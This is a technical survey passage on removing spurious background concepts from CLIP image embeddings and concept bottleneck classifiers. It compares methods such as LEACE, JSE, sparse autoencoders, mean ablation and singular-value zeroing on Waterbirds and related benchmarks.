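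A case with two features shows how this can happen. Let $f_b$ describe the background and $f_y$ the bird, both with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let $\rho$ be their correlation in the training data. LEACE leaves only combinations that are uncorrelated with the background. A combination $\alpha f_b+\beta f_y$ has this property when $\alpha+\beta\rho=0$, so the only feature left is

$$u=f_y-\rho f_b$$

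This feature contains the background with the opposite sign. The size of $u$ is $1-\rho$ when bird and background match and $1+\rho$ when they don't. With two equally common backgrounds and a match rate of 90%, $\rho$ is 0.8, so the size is 0.2 for matched birds and 1.8 for mismatched ones. A little noise is therefore enough to misclassify the matched birds.

Holstege and colleagues' simulated data fit this explanation. They drew 20 random numbers per example, two of which were correlated and determined the two labels. At a correlation of 0.9, the classifier after LEACE was about 53% accurate on matched examples and 92% accurate on mismatched ones.

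INLP damaged the simulated data differently. Its first classifier finds roughly the background direction, but the remaining bird feature still predicts the background because the two are correlated. INLP therefore removes the bird feature too. At the same correlation, average accuracy fell to 56%, close to chance. More data made this worse because a larger sample makes the remaining correlation easier to detect.

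LEACE overcorrects because it requires the background to be unpredictable. On correlated data, a classifier can predict the background from the bird alone, so meeting this requirement damages the information about the bird. Zhao and colleagues instead delete named directions, which may leave the background predictable from what remains. Their method avoids LEACE's overcorrection, but it can still delete a Varimax concept that mixes birds with water.

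### Methods that protect the task

JSE uses both the bird labels and the background labels. It trains two linear classifiers together, one for the bird and one for the background, and constrains their weight vectors to be orthogonal. It then projects out the bird direction and retrains both classifiers, repeating until no bird direction remains. The background direction from the last round is therefore orthogonal to all the bird directions. JSE removes that background direction and repeats the whole process to find more.

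JSE removes a direction only if it passes two statistical tests. The direction must predict the background better than always guessing the more common background would, and it must predict the background better than it predicts the bird. INLP lacks the second test, which lets JSE stop while the background is still predictable from the bird.

On CelebA, with hair colour as the label and sex as the cue, JSE raised worst-group accuracy from 55.3% to 74.4% at a match rate of 90%. The other four methods reached between 57% and 60%. Holstege and colleagues also removed sex and eyeglasses together, on a version of the dataset with a match rate of 80% for sex. For groups defined by hair colour and sex, worst-group accuracy was 80.0% after removing only sex and 78.7% after removing both. For groups defined by hair colour and glasses, it rose from 64.0% to 74.2% after removing only glasses, but to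 69.0% after removing both. Each removal seems to reduce the benefit of the other, although the smallest group with glasses had only 30 test images, so a single image changes its accuracy by 3.3 points. The gain from removing glasses suggests that this trained classifier relied on them, which the zero-shot results of Zhao and colleagues do not show.

JSE was less successful with text. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the task was to recognise contradictions and the cue was a pair of exclamation marks. At a match rate of 90%, worst-group accuracy was 63.4% with JSE, 67.6% with LEACE and 49.7% with no removal. Holstege and colleagues suspect that the language model had mixed the task with the cue during fine-tuning. They also applied the methods to a language model trained only on sentences without the exclamation marks. Such a model should not rely on the cue, so a good removal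 should not hurt its performance, and JSE was the only method that met this standard.

JSE also assumes that bird and background directions are at right angles. In a simulation where the angle was 75 degrees, it removed a little of the task direction and left a little of the cue, though it still did better than the other methods. An orthonormal concept dictionary makes a similar assumption and carries the same risk. If the true forest and duck directions are not at right angles, the dictionary can contain at most one of them unchanged.

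*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposes another method, SPLICE, which is unrelated to the word dictionary SpLiCE. It removes the direction in which embeddings vary with the cue and preserves the direction in which they vary with the task label. These two directions are usually not at right angles, so the projection must be oblique. Of all projections that meet both conditions, SPLICE uses the one that changes the embeddings least. In experiments with text, it tended to preserve average and worst-group accuracy better than earlier methods when task and cue were highly correlated.

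The benefit of keeping the task direction in place probably depends on the classifier. If SPLICE and LEACE delete the same direction, a newly trained linear classifier can use the same remaining part of the space after either projection, and without a penalty on its weights it could reach the same accuracy. The benefit should be larger for zero-shot classification, because the class texts stay fixed. The paper leaves to future work whether keeping the task direction in place guarantees good performance on the task.

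A user can also choose directly what to protect. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* takes this approach: the method (2026) collects directions to erase in a matrix $E$ and directions to retain in a matrix $R$. It then removes from $E$ whatever $R$ can explain:

$$E'=(I-RR^\top)E,\qquad P=I-E'E'^\top$$

The columns of $R$ are orthonormal, and the method makes the columns of $E'$ orthonormal again before building $P$. The edit therefore leaves any retained direction $q$ unchanged, since $Pq=q$.

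In zero-shot classification, protecting the difference between the class texts, $w$, would leave every prediction unchanged, because $Pw=w$ makes $Px\cdot w=x\cdot w$ for every image. It would also protect any bias towards water in the class texts. A better choice would be to protect directions that distinguish bird species, learned from images with balanced backgrounds.

### When the cue can be recovered

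A cue may remain in edited embeddings even when detection scores are low. An existing classifier may fail because its weights no longer suit those embeddings, so the eyeglasses results of Bhalla and colleagues left open whether the cue was gone. Zeroing deletes a coefficient, but someone may still be able to infer its value from the remaining coefficients.

LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the background label, but only on data like the training data. When Holstege and colleagues tested the edited embeddings of their simulated examples on new data without the correlation, the embeddings still contained some information about the cue. This happens because the feature $u=f_y-\rho f_b$ is uncorrelated with the background only as long as bird and background have the correlation $\rho$. With $\rho=0.8$ in training and no correlation in the new data, $u$ has a correlation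 of −0.62 with the background feature.

A better test trains a new probe on the edited embeddings, but the choice of images is important. On the Waterbirds training split, a probe that recognised every bird and knew nothing else could still predict the background with 95% accuracy. The test therefore needs images in which each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds:

1. Edit the embeddings and split the balanced images into two parts.
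2. On one part, train a new probe to distinguish water from land.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other part, where guessing would score 50%.
4. Do the same for the original embeddings and the full reconstruction.
5. Train a probe for the kind of bird on the same three sets of embeddings.

If the edit works as intended, the background probe's accuracy drops to about 50% while the bird probe's stays the same. The probes' accuracy on the full reconstruction shows how much of any loss comes from discarding the residual.

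A nonlinear probe may still recover a concept when a linear probe fails. Suppose one remaining number is always 0 for land backgrounds and either −1 or +1, equally often, for water backgrounds. Its average is 0 for both, so no linear classifier can separate them perfectly using this number alone, but squaring it does. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that nonlinear predictors can often recover a concept after linear erasure, and that methods designed to prevent this don't fully remove the concept either. This matters less for zero-shot classification, whose margin is linear, than for embeddings that other people will use.

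In language models, deleted knowledge can also return with more training. Suslik and colleagues erased topics from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then fine-tuned the model on a few paragraphs about each topic. With earlier methods, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the topic returned to 70–76%, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy reached only 35% when they used a method based on the same kind of factorisation throughout and also removed the topic from the vectors of individual word fragments. Some of the recovered accuracy may come from relearning the facts, but the difference between the methods suggests that the earlier ones left much of the knowledge in place.

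### Weakening a coefficient instead of deleting it

Zero is only one possible setting. The user could also multiply the coefficient by a factor $s$ between 0 and 1. In the entangled case, this gives a margin of

$$0.06y+s\,(0.16y+0.4b)+\text{noise}$$

| Factor $s$ | Matched birds | Mismatched birds | Average with 95% matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no edit) | 100% | 4% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 27% | 96% |
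| 0.25 | 98% | 50% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 64% | 87% |
| 0 (zeroing) | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Zeroing gives the highest worst-group accuracy in this example, but setting $s=0.25$ achieves most of the improvement. Accuracy on mismatched birds rises from 4% to 50%, and the average stays at 95%. Going from there to zero adds another 23 points on mismatched birds but lowers average accuracy by 22 points.

The factor can also be negative, which subtracts more than the concept's full contribution. Suslik and colleagues often erased a topic more effectively this way. In the bird example, $s=-0.1$ would lower accuracy to 52% on matched birds and raise it to 80% on mismatched ones, the same reversal as with LEACE. If a coefficient has a large average, the factor should apply only to its deviation from that average, because weakening the whole coefficient also shifts the threshold.

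A more flexible method varies the factor with the size of the coefficient. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, tested this on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1. For each neuron, their method estimates how likely an activation $a$ is under each of several concepts. From these densities $f$ it calculates the probability that the activation came from the target concept $c$, assuming that all concepts are equally common, and reduces the activation accordingly:

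$$\pi(a)=\frac{f(a\mid c)}{\sum_m f(a\mid m)},\qquad \tilde a=\bigl(1-\pi(a)\bigr)\,a$$

With two concepts, if an activation is three times as likely under the target as under the other, $\pi$ is 0.75 and a quarter of the activation remains. Activations more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target's average stay unchanged, because the estimates are unreliable there.

They measured each edit's selectivity, meaning how much more it harmed recognition of the target concept than of the others, and the rise in perplexity, which indicates how much worse the model has become at predicting text. In the sparse autoencoders for Gemma, setting whole neurons to zero was the least selective of five methods on 36 of 40 measures. In all 25 perplexity comparisons, zeroing raised perplexity the most and the graded method raised it the least. For example, when the target was a news topic in one of the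 autoencoders, perplexity rose by 4.8 with zeroing and by 0.2 with the graded method.

Part of this difference comes from the choice of neurons. The zeroing method selects neurons that respond strongly to the target, even if they respond just as strongly to other concepts, whereas the graded method takes the other concepts into account. Range masking is a closer comparison, because it also selects neurons that respond strongly to the target but suppresses them only when their activation is in the target's typical range. In the same autoencoder, range masking always raised perplexity less than zeroing, but it was more selective in accuracy on only three of the five datasets. So the evidence that partial suppression does less collateral damage is stronger than the evidence that it is more selective.

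All of this evidence comes from language models, and image embeddings may behave differently. The graded method would need images labelled by background to estimate its densities. If those images came from the Waterbirds training split, most of the examples for "water" would show waterbirds, and the method would weaken information about the bird along with the background. A single factor $s$ needs fewer labels. A user could choose it on the 1,199 validation images of Waterbirds, after deciding how much average accuracy to give up to improve accuracy on the worst group.

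## Deleting background concepts from concept bottleneck classifiers

A concept bottleneck classifier scores how well an image matches each concept in a list, such as "hooked beak" or "lake", and then computes the class from those scores alone. The second step is usually a small linear layer trained on labelled images, like the probe that Bhalla and colleagues trained on word coefficients. For each class $c$, the layer has one weight per concept and a constant $b_c$. Deleting a concept means setting its weights to zero.

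Deleting a concept from a bottleneck differs from the edit of Zhao and colleagues, who rebuild the embedding and classify it zero-shot. In their method, the class texts determine how much each concept counts. In a bottleneck, training sets the weights and constants together, on images that contain the spurious cue. If forests predict landbirds well, "forest" can get a large weight while the beak concepts get almost none, especially since most bottlenecks penalise extra weights to keep the explanation short. Deleting "forest" then leaves weights that were fitted with it present. However, the layer is small, so refitting it takes little compute.

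*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) was an early test of concept deletion. It used MetaShift, a collection of everyday photographs in which the things that usually appear with an object change between training and test. For a classifier trained on tables with dogs, the edit deleted the weight of "dog" for the class "table". Over ten such shifts, these deletions achieved almost half the gain of fine-tuning on the test domain. They helped less in a hybrid model that adds a residual part to the concepts, which may still contain information about the dog.

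### Ten concepts from a sparse autoencoder

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, learned the concepts from CLIP instead of choosing them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which expands an embedding $x$ into a much longer list of coefficients and rebuilds it from them:

$$a=\max(0,W_E^\top x),\qquad \hat x=W_D^\top a$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total of the coefficients:

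$$\lVert\hat x-x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j a_j$$

The penalty leaves most coefficients at zero for any one image. For the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the autoencoder turned 1,024 numbers into 8,192 coefficients. Its dictionary was learned from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, not from Waterbirds.

Each concept is named after the word with the closest text embedding, from a list of 20,000 common English words. Editing the classifier by concept name therefore depends on this vocabulary. Two concepts were called "bridges" until Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list. When they removed the word "bridge" instead, the names became "Prague" and "Lisbon". In a survey with 22 responses, people found concepts more coherent when the concept vector was close to its word, so a low similarity is a reason to look at the images before deleting a concept.

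The deletion test used Waterbirds-100, the harder version of Waterbirds with no mismatched birds in the training set. Rao and colleagues trained a linear layer without constants, kept the five largest weights for each class, and sorted the ten concepts by hand:

| Class | Bird concepts | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | sparrow, parrot, crow | forest, clic |
| Waterbird | gull, ducks | landing, beach, canoeing |

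They then deleted either the right-hand column or the middle one, without retraining.

| Group | Before | Only bird concepts | No bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Landbird on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| All test images | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |

Keeping only the bird concepts raised accuracy by 15.3 and 13.8 points in the two mismatched groups and lowered it by less than 2 points in each of the other two. This is better evidence than the SpLiCE experiment provided, because it covers all four groups and both kinds of background. The classifier did not trade accuracy on waterbirds for accuracy on landbirds, so a shifted threshold can't explain the improvement.

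The bird concepts still contain some background, however. A classifier that ignored the background would be about equally accurate on land and water. After the edit, accuracy on waterbirds is still 20.1 points higher on water than on land, compared with 35.8 before. For landbirds, the difference between backgrounds fell from 27.3 points to 10.2. Rao and colleagues expect concepts to pick up background in this way, since CLIP's own spurious correlations carry over into them. In one of their examples, the concept "plane" responds to an airport terminal. Similarly, "gull" may respond a little to the sea.

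Information about the bird must also leak into some of the "other" concepts. Without the bird concepts, the classifier labels 95.0% of landbirds on land as landbirds. If the remaining concepts described only the background, it would label waterbirds on land as landbirds at the same rate and get about 5% of them right, but it gets 28.8% right.

A more recent comparison suggests that the results depend heavily on which concepts are deleted. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) started from a linear probe on CLIP ViT-B/32 and automatically chose which concepts to delete. Deleting concepts from a sparse autoencoder improved accuracy on waterbirds on land by 5%, while a method that traces how concepts pass through the encoder's layers improved it by 23%. Unlike earlier studies, the experiment also deleted randomly chosen active concepts as a control. However, it shares a weakness with the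 SpLiCE test in that it measured accuracy only on the two groups with land backgrounds.

### When deletion moves the threshold

The third experiment on Waterbirds went badly. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, from June 2026, Bénard and colleagues used the cosine similarity between an image and a concept's text as the score, rescaled so that the lowest value in the training images is 0 and the highest is 1. They replaced the linear layer with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each one corrects the errors of those before it. A mathematical tool called the Hoeffding decomposition then rewrites the output of the trees as a sum of one curve $f_{cj}$ per concept, applied to the concept's score $a_j$:

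$$\text{score}_c=b_c+\sum_j f_{cj}(a_j)$$

A curve can stay flat, rise steeply where the concept becomes recognisable, and flatten out again, which a straight line cannot do.

The tree-based classifier and a linear one each used about ten concepts per class, from a list of 533. Bénard and colleagues classed four of the tree-based classifier's concepts as bird concepts: a hooked seabird beak and duck-like, gull-like and tree-clinging bodies. The background concepts were "harbor", "lake", "sea", "tree" and a few textures such as "lacelike". They compared deleting the background concepts with refitting on only the concepts they kept.

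| Classifier and edit | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water | Mean of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, original | 61.2% | 22.1% | 99.7% | 88.3% | 67.8% |
| Linear, background deleted | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Linear, refitted on bird concepts | 74.5% | 35.2% | 99.6% | 77.3% | 71.6% |
| Linear, bird concepts deleted | 61.6% | 7.3% | 99.7% | 83.0% | 62.9% |
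| Linear, refitted on background | 50.1% | 14.6% | 99.6% | 86.9% | 62.8% |
| Trees, original | 58.0% | 34.9% | 99.6% | 89.3% | 70.4% |
| Trees, background deleted | 97.7% | 11.7% | 100.0% | 36.1% | 61.4% |
| Trees, refitted on bird concepts | 68.1% | 41.3% | 98.9% | 82.7% | 72.7% |
| Trees, bird concepts deleted | 45.5% | 22.1% | 99.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |
| Trees, refitted on background | 47.6% | 23.2% | 99.1% | 90.0% | 65.0% |

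For the tree-based classifier, deleting the background concepts raised accuracy on landbirds on water by 39.7 points, but lowered it by 23.2 points on waterbirds on land and by 53.2 points on waterbirds on water. Reporting only the first group would have made the deletion look successful. Refitting on the bird concepts improved accuracy in both mismatched groups, by 10.1 and 6.4 points.

Bénard and colleagues attribute the collapse to bad calibration, since with so few concepts, deletion without retraining leaves scores that no longer suit the decision between the classes. The group accuracies support this explanation. After the deletion, the classifier predicts "waterbird" for 36.1% of waterbirds on water but only 2.3% of landbirds on water. It can still distinguish the birds, but it now predicts "landbird" far too often, much as in the offset example of the previous section.

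How the curves are constructed may have caused the shift. The decomposition first produces curves that each average zero over the data, and deleting one of these would be mean ablation. The algorithm's last step then moves each curve to equal zero at the lowest concept score and adjusts the constant to compensate. If the deletion used the curves from this last step, removing "lake" had the same effect as giving every photograph the lowest lake score in the training set. Three of the deleted concepts described water and only one described trees, so the deletion mostly removed evidence for "waterbird".

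The linear classifier's result after deletion is harder to believe. Bénard and colleagues describe it as a trivial predictor with no signal left. A predictor that always gives the same answer would get both groups of one class right and both groups of the other wrong. The published accuracies are instead those of a classifier that sorts all the test images perfectly by background, even though its background concepts have been deleted. The most likely explanation is a reporting error, such as group accuracies placed in the wrong columns, since a constant answer would give the same mean accuracy of 50%.

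The same paper repeated the MetaShift test, and deletion again harmed the linear classifier more than the tree-based one. Over six shifts, the linear classifier's average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 78.1%, while the tree-based classifier's fell from 84.8% to 83.1%. In one shift, the training photographs showed beds with cats and the test photographs showed beds with dogs. Deleting "cat" reduced the linear classifier's accuracy on beds from 78% to zero.

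Bénard and colleagues conclude that the linear classifier had relied entirely on cats. But it had recognised 78% of the beds in photographs that were supposed to contain dogs instead of cats, so cats can't have been the only evidence. Either the cat concept also responds to dogs, or its score adds a similar amount to every image's score for "bed".

CLIP's similarity scores make the second possibility plausible. In the same paper, the scores on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, average about 0.15, and 90% lie between 0.11 and 0.19. A concept therefore contributes something to every image, even those where it is absent, and deleting it removes a constant several times larger than the variation. Rescaling the lowest score to zero reduces this constant without eliminating it, because a typical image scores well above the minimum.

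This may be why deletion worked for Rao and colleagues with just ten concepts. Their result also means that having few concepts does not by itself explain the collapse. Their autoencoder sets most coefficients to exactly zero, so deleting "canoeing" has no effect on a photograph where that coefficient is already zero. Their layer also had no constants fitted to offset the deleted terms. None of the papers compares the two kinds of score with everything else held equal, so this explanation is untested.

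### Turning deletions into training weights

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, treat deletion as the first of two steps in repairing a model. They argue that deletion alone may not be enough because the remaining concepts can partly encode the deleted ones, and because the classifier may have neglected useful concepts while relying on the spurious ones. Their method, CBDebug, uses a person's judgement about concepts to change the training data.

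Enouen and Galhotra tested it on two kinds of bottleneck. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 concepts, which are patches of training images. A post-hoc bottleneck on CLIP ViT-L/14 keeps 10 to 30 text concepts. Six computer science graduate students viewed the patches or concept names and flagged those that seemed irrelevant to the class. On Waterbirds, pairs of students agreed on 97.9% of the patch concepts but only 51.4% of the text concepts. For the text concepts, they also asked GPT-3.5 to flag anything that was not a physical attribute of the object and might correlate with the label through bias in the data. GPT-3.5 flagged more concepts than the students did.

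The flags then go through the following steps:

1. Compute the scores of the flagged concepts for every training image. These stand in for background labels.
2. Make a copy of the data in which the class labels are shuffled, so that they no longer correlate with these scores.
3. Train a classifier to estimate the probability $\eta$ that a pair of label and scores comes from the shuffled copy, and give each image the weight $u=\eta/(1-\eta)$.
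4. Alter some of the low-weight images by adding a flagged concept, for example by blending a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water.
5. Retrain on the weighted and altered images.

For the text bottleneck, the last step refits only the linear layer. For PIP-Net, it fine-tunes the whole network.

A waterbird in front of bamboo is rare in the original data and more common in the shuffled copy, so it gets a high weight. Enouen and Galhotra report the average weights from one student's flags. The last column gives the weights that would make bird and background independent if the background labels were known. Each weight is the number of images expected in a group under independence, divided by the actual number.

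| Group | Training images | Average weight | Weight for independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The estimated weights reduce the background imbalance within each class but don't remove it. Waterbirds on water make up 95% of their class before weighting and about 61% of its total weight afterwards. Landbirds on land still have 88% of the weight of their class. The concept scores are therefore a usable but imperfect substitute for background labels, at least with these flags.

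The results below are worst-group accuracies. "Plain refit" means retraining on the unchanged data after deleting the concepts. MetaShift here is the task of telling cats from dogs, with indoor and outdoor scenes as the cue, so its figures aren't comparable to those for beds and tables.

| Concepts and flags | Dataset | Original | Deletion only | Plain refit | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, students | Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
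| Patches, students | MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Texts, students | Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Texts, students | MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |
| Texts, GPT-3.5 | Waterbirds | 25.8% | 2.5% | 38.0% | 58.3% |
| Texts, GPT-3.5 | MetaShift | 84.5% | 79.6% | 83.0% | 87.5% |
| Texts, GPT-3.5 | CelebA | 8.7% | 6.5% | 22.2% | 51.3% |

With the students' flags, CBDebug beat deletion alone on Waterbirds by 5.0 points for patches and 38.0 for texts, and on MetaShift by 2.3 and 15.4 points. The text margins are larger partly because deletion made the text classifiers worse. CBDebug beat the original text classifier by 26.1 points on Waterbirds and 4.8 on MetaShift.

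Deletion seems to have moved the threshold here as well. On CelebA, it reduced average accuracy from 76.2% to 19.9%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers. The edited classifier apparently answered "blond" for nearly every photograph. Always answering "blond" would score 13.3%, the share of blond people in the test photographs.

Plain refitting corrects the classifier's threshold but can bring back the spurious cue. Enouen and Galhotra list "water" and "bamboo" among the top concepts of a refitted text classifier on Waterbirds, where they replace deleted concepts such as "lake" and "forest". Bénard and colleagues avoided such replacements by refitting only on the concepts they had approved. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) offers a faster alternative, a formula that approximates the model that retraining without a concept would produce. Because the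 formula approximates retraining on the same biased images, the resulting model would presumably keep their correlations too.

Most of CBDebug's gain on Waterbirds with text concepts comes from reweighting. Reweighting alone reached 55.6% with the students' flags and 61.9% with GPT-3.5's, slightly more than the full method. The altered images helped in the other comparisons on Waterbirds and MetaShift. These differences are uncertain because the full method's 51.9% with the students' flags had a standard deviation of 16.2 points over six sessions. Enouen and Galhotra acknowledge this variability, and that one flag per concept cannot handle a concept that is spurious for one class and relevant to another.

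### Deciding whether to refit

Deletion is enough when the remaining concepts already have sensible weights and the classifier's scores did not depend on the deleted ones to reach the decision threshold. The second condition is easy to check on ordinary labelled images, even if none show birds on mismatched backgrounds. In the tree-based classifier, deletion reduced accuracy on waterbirds on water from 89.3% to 36.1%, a drop that an ordinary validation set would have revealed.

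If one class collapses in this way, the easiest fix is to refit only the constants $b_c$ or to use mean ablation. Refitting the constants requires class labels but no background labels, and a modest set of images should be enough because there are so few constants to estimate. None of these studies tried refitting only the constants, which would show how much of the benefit of retraining comes from new weights and how much from a better threshold.

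New weights are necessary if training gave the useful concepts too little weight. Fitting them requires class labels for the training images and a list of concepts the layer may use. It also works much better if some images break the correlation between bird and background. Standard Waterbirds has 240 such images, and reweighting can make them count for more. Waterbirds-100 has none, so reweighting cannot separate bird from background, and the user would have to alter images or collect new ones. Bénard and colleagues say that their mismatched groups appeared only in the test set, but they also describe the training birds as "predominantly" on their usual backgrounds, so it is unclear whether their refit used any mismatched images.

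The scores of flagged concepts can replace background labels in training, but the labels are still needed to measure worst-group accuracy and are valuable for training where they exist. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 72.0% on Waterbirds for its best concept bottleneck, compared with 86.0% for GroupDRO and 92.9% for DFR, two methods designed for robustness across groups that do not explain their predictions through concepts.

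## How zeroing compares with other ways of removing the background

The edits described so far change an embedding's coefficients or the classifier applied to them. Some other methods intervene inside the image encoder, before the embedding is complete. Others edit the finished embedding but derive the unwanted directions from text instead of a dictionary. Most of these methods have results on Waterbirds, but few of the results are directly comparable because the models, prompts and averages differ.

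### Replacing parts of the encoder with their averages

The image encoders of ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and pass them through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between patches, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each patch separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, and the final total becomes the embedding. If one treats the last normalisation step as linear, the embedding $z$ is a sum:

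$$z=c_{\text{init}}+\sum_i c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the direct contribution of component $i$, a head or an MLP in one of the last few layers, and $c_{\text{init}}$ collects everything else. The encoder's own structure therefore provides a decomposition, but into network components rather than concepts.

Balasubramanian and colleagues searched these components for location. They described it with seven words: sea, beach, forest, desert, city, sky and marsh. For each component, they measured how closely its contribution along these word directions followed that of the whole embedding across ImageNet photographs. They then chose the ten components whose score for location most exceeded their score for birds, and set each to its average over Waterbirds:

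$$\hat z=z-\sum_{i\in S}(c_i-\bar c_i)$$

Mean ablation avoids the threshold shift that zeroing can cause. The table shows the accuracies of CLIP ViT-B/16 on a regenerated version of Waterbirds.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| Landbird on water | 53.4% | 74.4% |
| Waterbird on land | 50.7% | 74.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Mean of groups | 72.7% | 79.0% |

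The background affects accuracy much less after the edit. The gap in accuracy between water and land backgrounds fell from 41.3 points to 6.8 for waterbirds, and from 41.4 to 11.3 for landbirds. Both kinds of bird improved on the wrong background and got worse on the right one, so a shifted threshold cannot explain the result.

The edit raises average accuracy by 6.3 points when all four groups count equally, as in Balasubramanian and colleagues' calculation, but lowers it from 92.1% to 84.2% when the groups are weighted by their shares of the original training split. A user whose photographs mostly show birds in their usual surroundings would therefore lose accuracy.

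They made the same edit in five other vision transformers, and worst-group accuracy improved in all of them, by between 1.1 points for DINOv2, which started at 96.7%, and 11.1 points for DINO. They did not compare this with editing ten randomly chosen components. They also found that one component often encodes several features and that several components share one feature, so averaging a whole component probably removes some of the bird and leaves some of the background.

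### Setting singular values to zero

Gentile and colleagues split each attention head into smaller parts. What a head writes into the running total depends on a matrix $W$, which has a singular value decomposition with up to 64 terms in the model they used. If $h$ is the mix of patches that the head attends to, its output is

$$hW=\sum_{j}\sigma_j\,(h\cdot u_j)\,v_j^\top$$

Each term resembles a concept in a dictionary, with direction $v_j$ and, for this image, coefficient $\sigma_j(h\cdot u_j)$. Setting the singular value $\sigma_j$ to zero removes the term for every image. The user edits the weights once, and the model then runs as before.

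For Waterbirds, the procedure was as follows:

1. Decompose the 64 heads in the last four layers of an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 model, which gives 4,096 singular vectors.
2. Describe each vector with five concepts from ConceptNet, a database with about 1.35 million entries.
3. Have the language model GPT-5-mini rate from 1 to 5 how strongly each description relates to background or location.
4. Set the singular value to zero if the rating is 3 or higher.

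The second step resembles SpLiCE but uses a different rule to pick concepts. A method that only looks for the best fit may combine concepts that have nothing to do with each other, which makes the description hard to rate. Gentile and colleagues therefore add a bonus for similarity to the concepts already in the set $S$. With $r$ as the part of the vector that these concepts do not yet explain, the next concept $\gamma$ is the one with the highest value of

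$$r\cdot\gamma+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\gamma\cdot\gamma_s$$

With $\lambda=0.3$, one vector's description was "ocean beach", "surf culture", "sandiego", "catalina island" and "southern california", which a rater could easily recognise as a location.

The edit raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7% and worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6%. Zeroing the same number of random singular values instead lowered them to 72.0% and 45.1%, averaged over five runs. This control, which Zhao and colleagues' experiment lacked, shows that the gain depends on which vectors are removed. However, the random vectors may have contributed less to the embedding than the flagged ones.

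Gentile and colleagues also compared their edit with TextSpan, an earlier method that describes whole heads. Zeroing the heads that TextSpan linked to the background gave an average accuracy of 81.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 68.0%. Their finer edit scored 0.9 and 2.6 points higher, respectively. They regard this as evidence for editing parts of a head, but the advantage is small. If the worst group is one of the two waterbird groups, which have 642 test images each, the finer edit's worst-group accuracy of 70.6% has a margin of error of 3.5 points.

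The method is called data-free because choosing the vectors requires no images of birds and no labels, but it uses the average embedding of a large image collection, CC12M, to centre the vectors before describing them.

A second experiment suggests that such an edit can leave much of a concept in place. Gentile and colleagues flagged vectors related to nudity, violence and other unsafe content, then tested whether unsafe queries retrieved the matching safe item among the top ten results. The edit raised the rate from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose from different CLIP weights, reached 46.3% and 62.3%. The edit does not change earlier layers or any of the MLPs, which may also carry the concept. They could also carry background information, and nobody has trained a new probe on the edited Waterbirds embeddings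 to check whether any remains.

### Removing concepts between the layers

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* describes an edit of the MLPs, the part that Gentile and colleagues leave alone. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to imitate the network's computation instead of copying its input. With $x^l$ as the input to the MLP in layer $l$, the transcoder computes sparse coefficients $a^l$ and predicts the MLP's output from the coefficients of this layer and all earlier ones:

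$$a^l=\phi(W_{\text{enc}}^l x^l),\qquad \hat y^l=\sum_{l'\le l}W_{\text{dec}}^{l'\to l}a^{l'}$$

The function $\phi$ keeps only a few coefficients above zero, so for a given image one can trace which concepts in early layers influenced which concepts in later ones, and which of them affected the classification. The resulting graph is called a concept circuit.

The Waterbirds edit builds one circuit from training images with water backgrounds and another from training images with land backgrounds. Concepts in both circuits should describe birds. The edit sets concepts found in only one circuit to their averages, since these should describe a background. The classifier is a linear probe trained on CLIP ViT-B/32, and the test covers the same two groups as the SpLiCE experiment.

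| Edit | Landbird on land | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| SpLiCE, forest words removed | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK sparse autoencoder | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Random active concepts | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Concept circuit | 0.95 | 0.71 |

For images of waterbirds on land, the circuit edit gained 11 points more than SpLiCE. The figures for SpLiCE and the unedited classifier match those Bhalla and colleagues published. If they come from that paper, the two edits may have started from different probes, because Bhalla and colleagues trained theirs on word coefficients.

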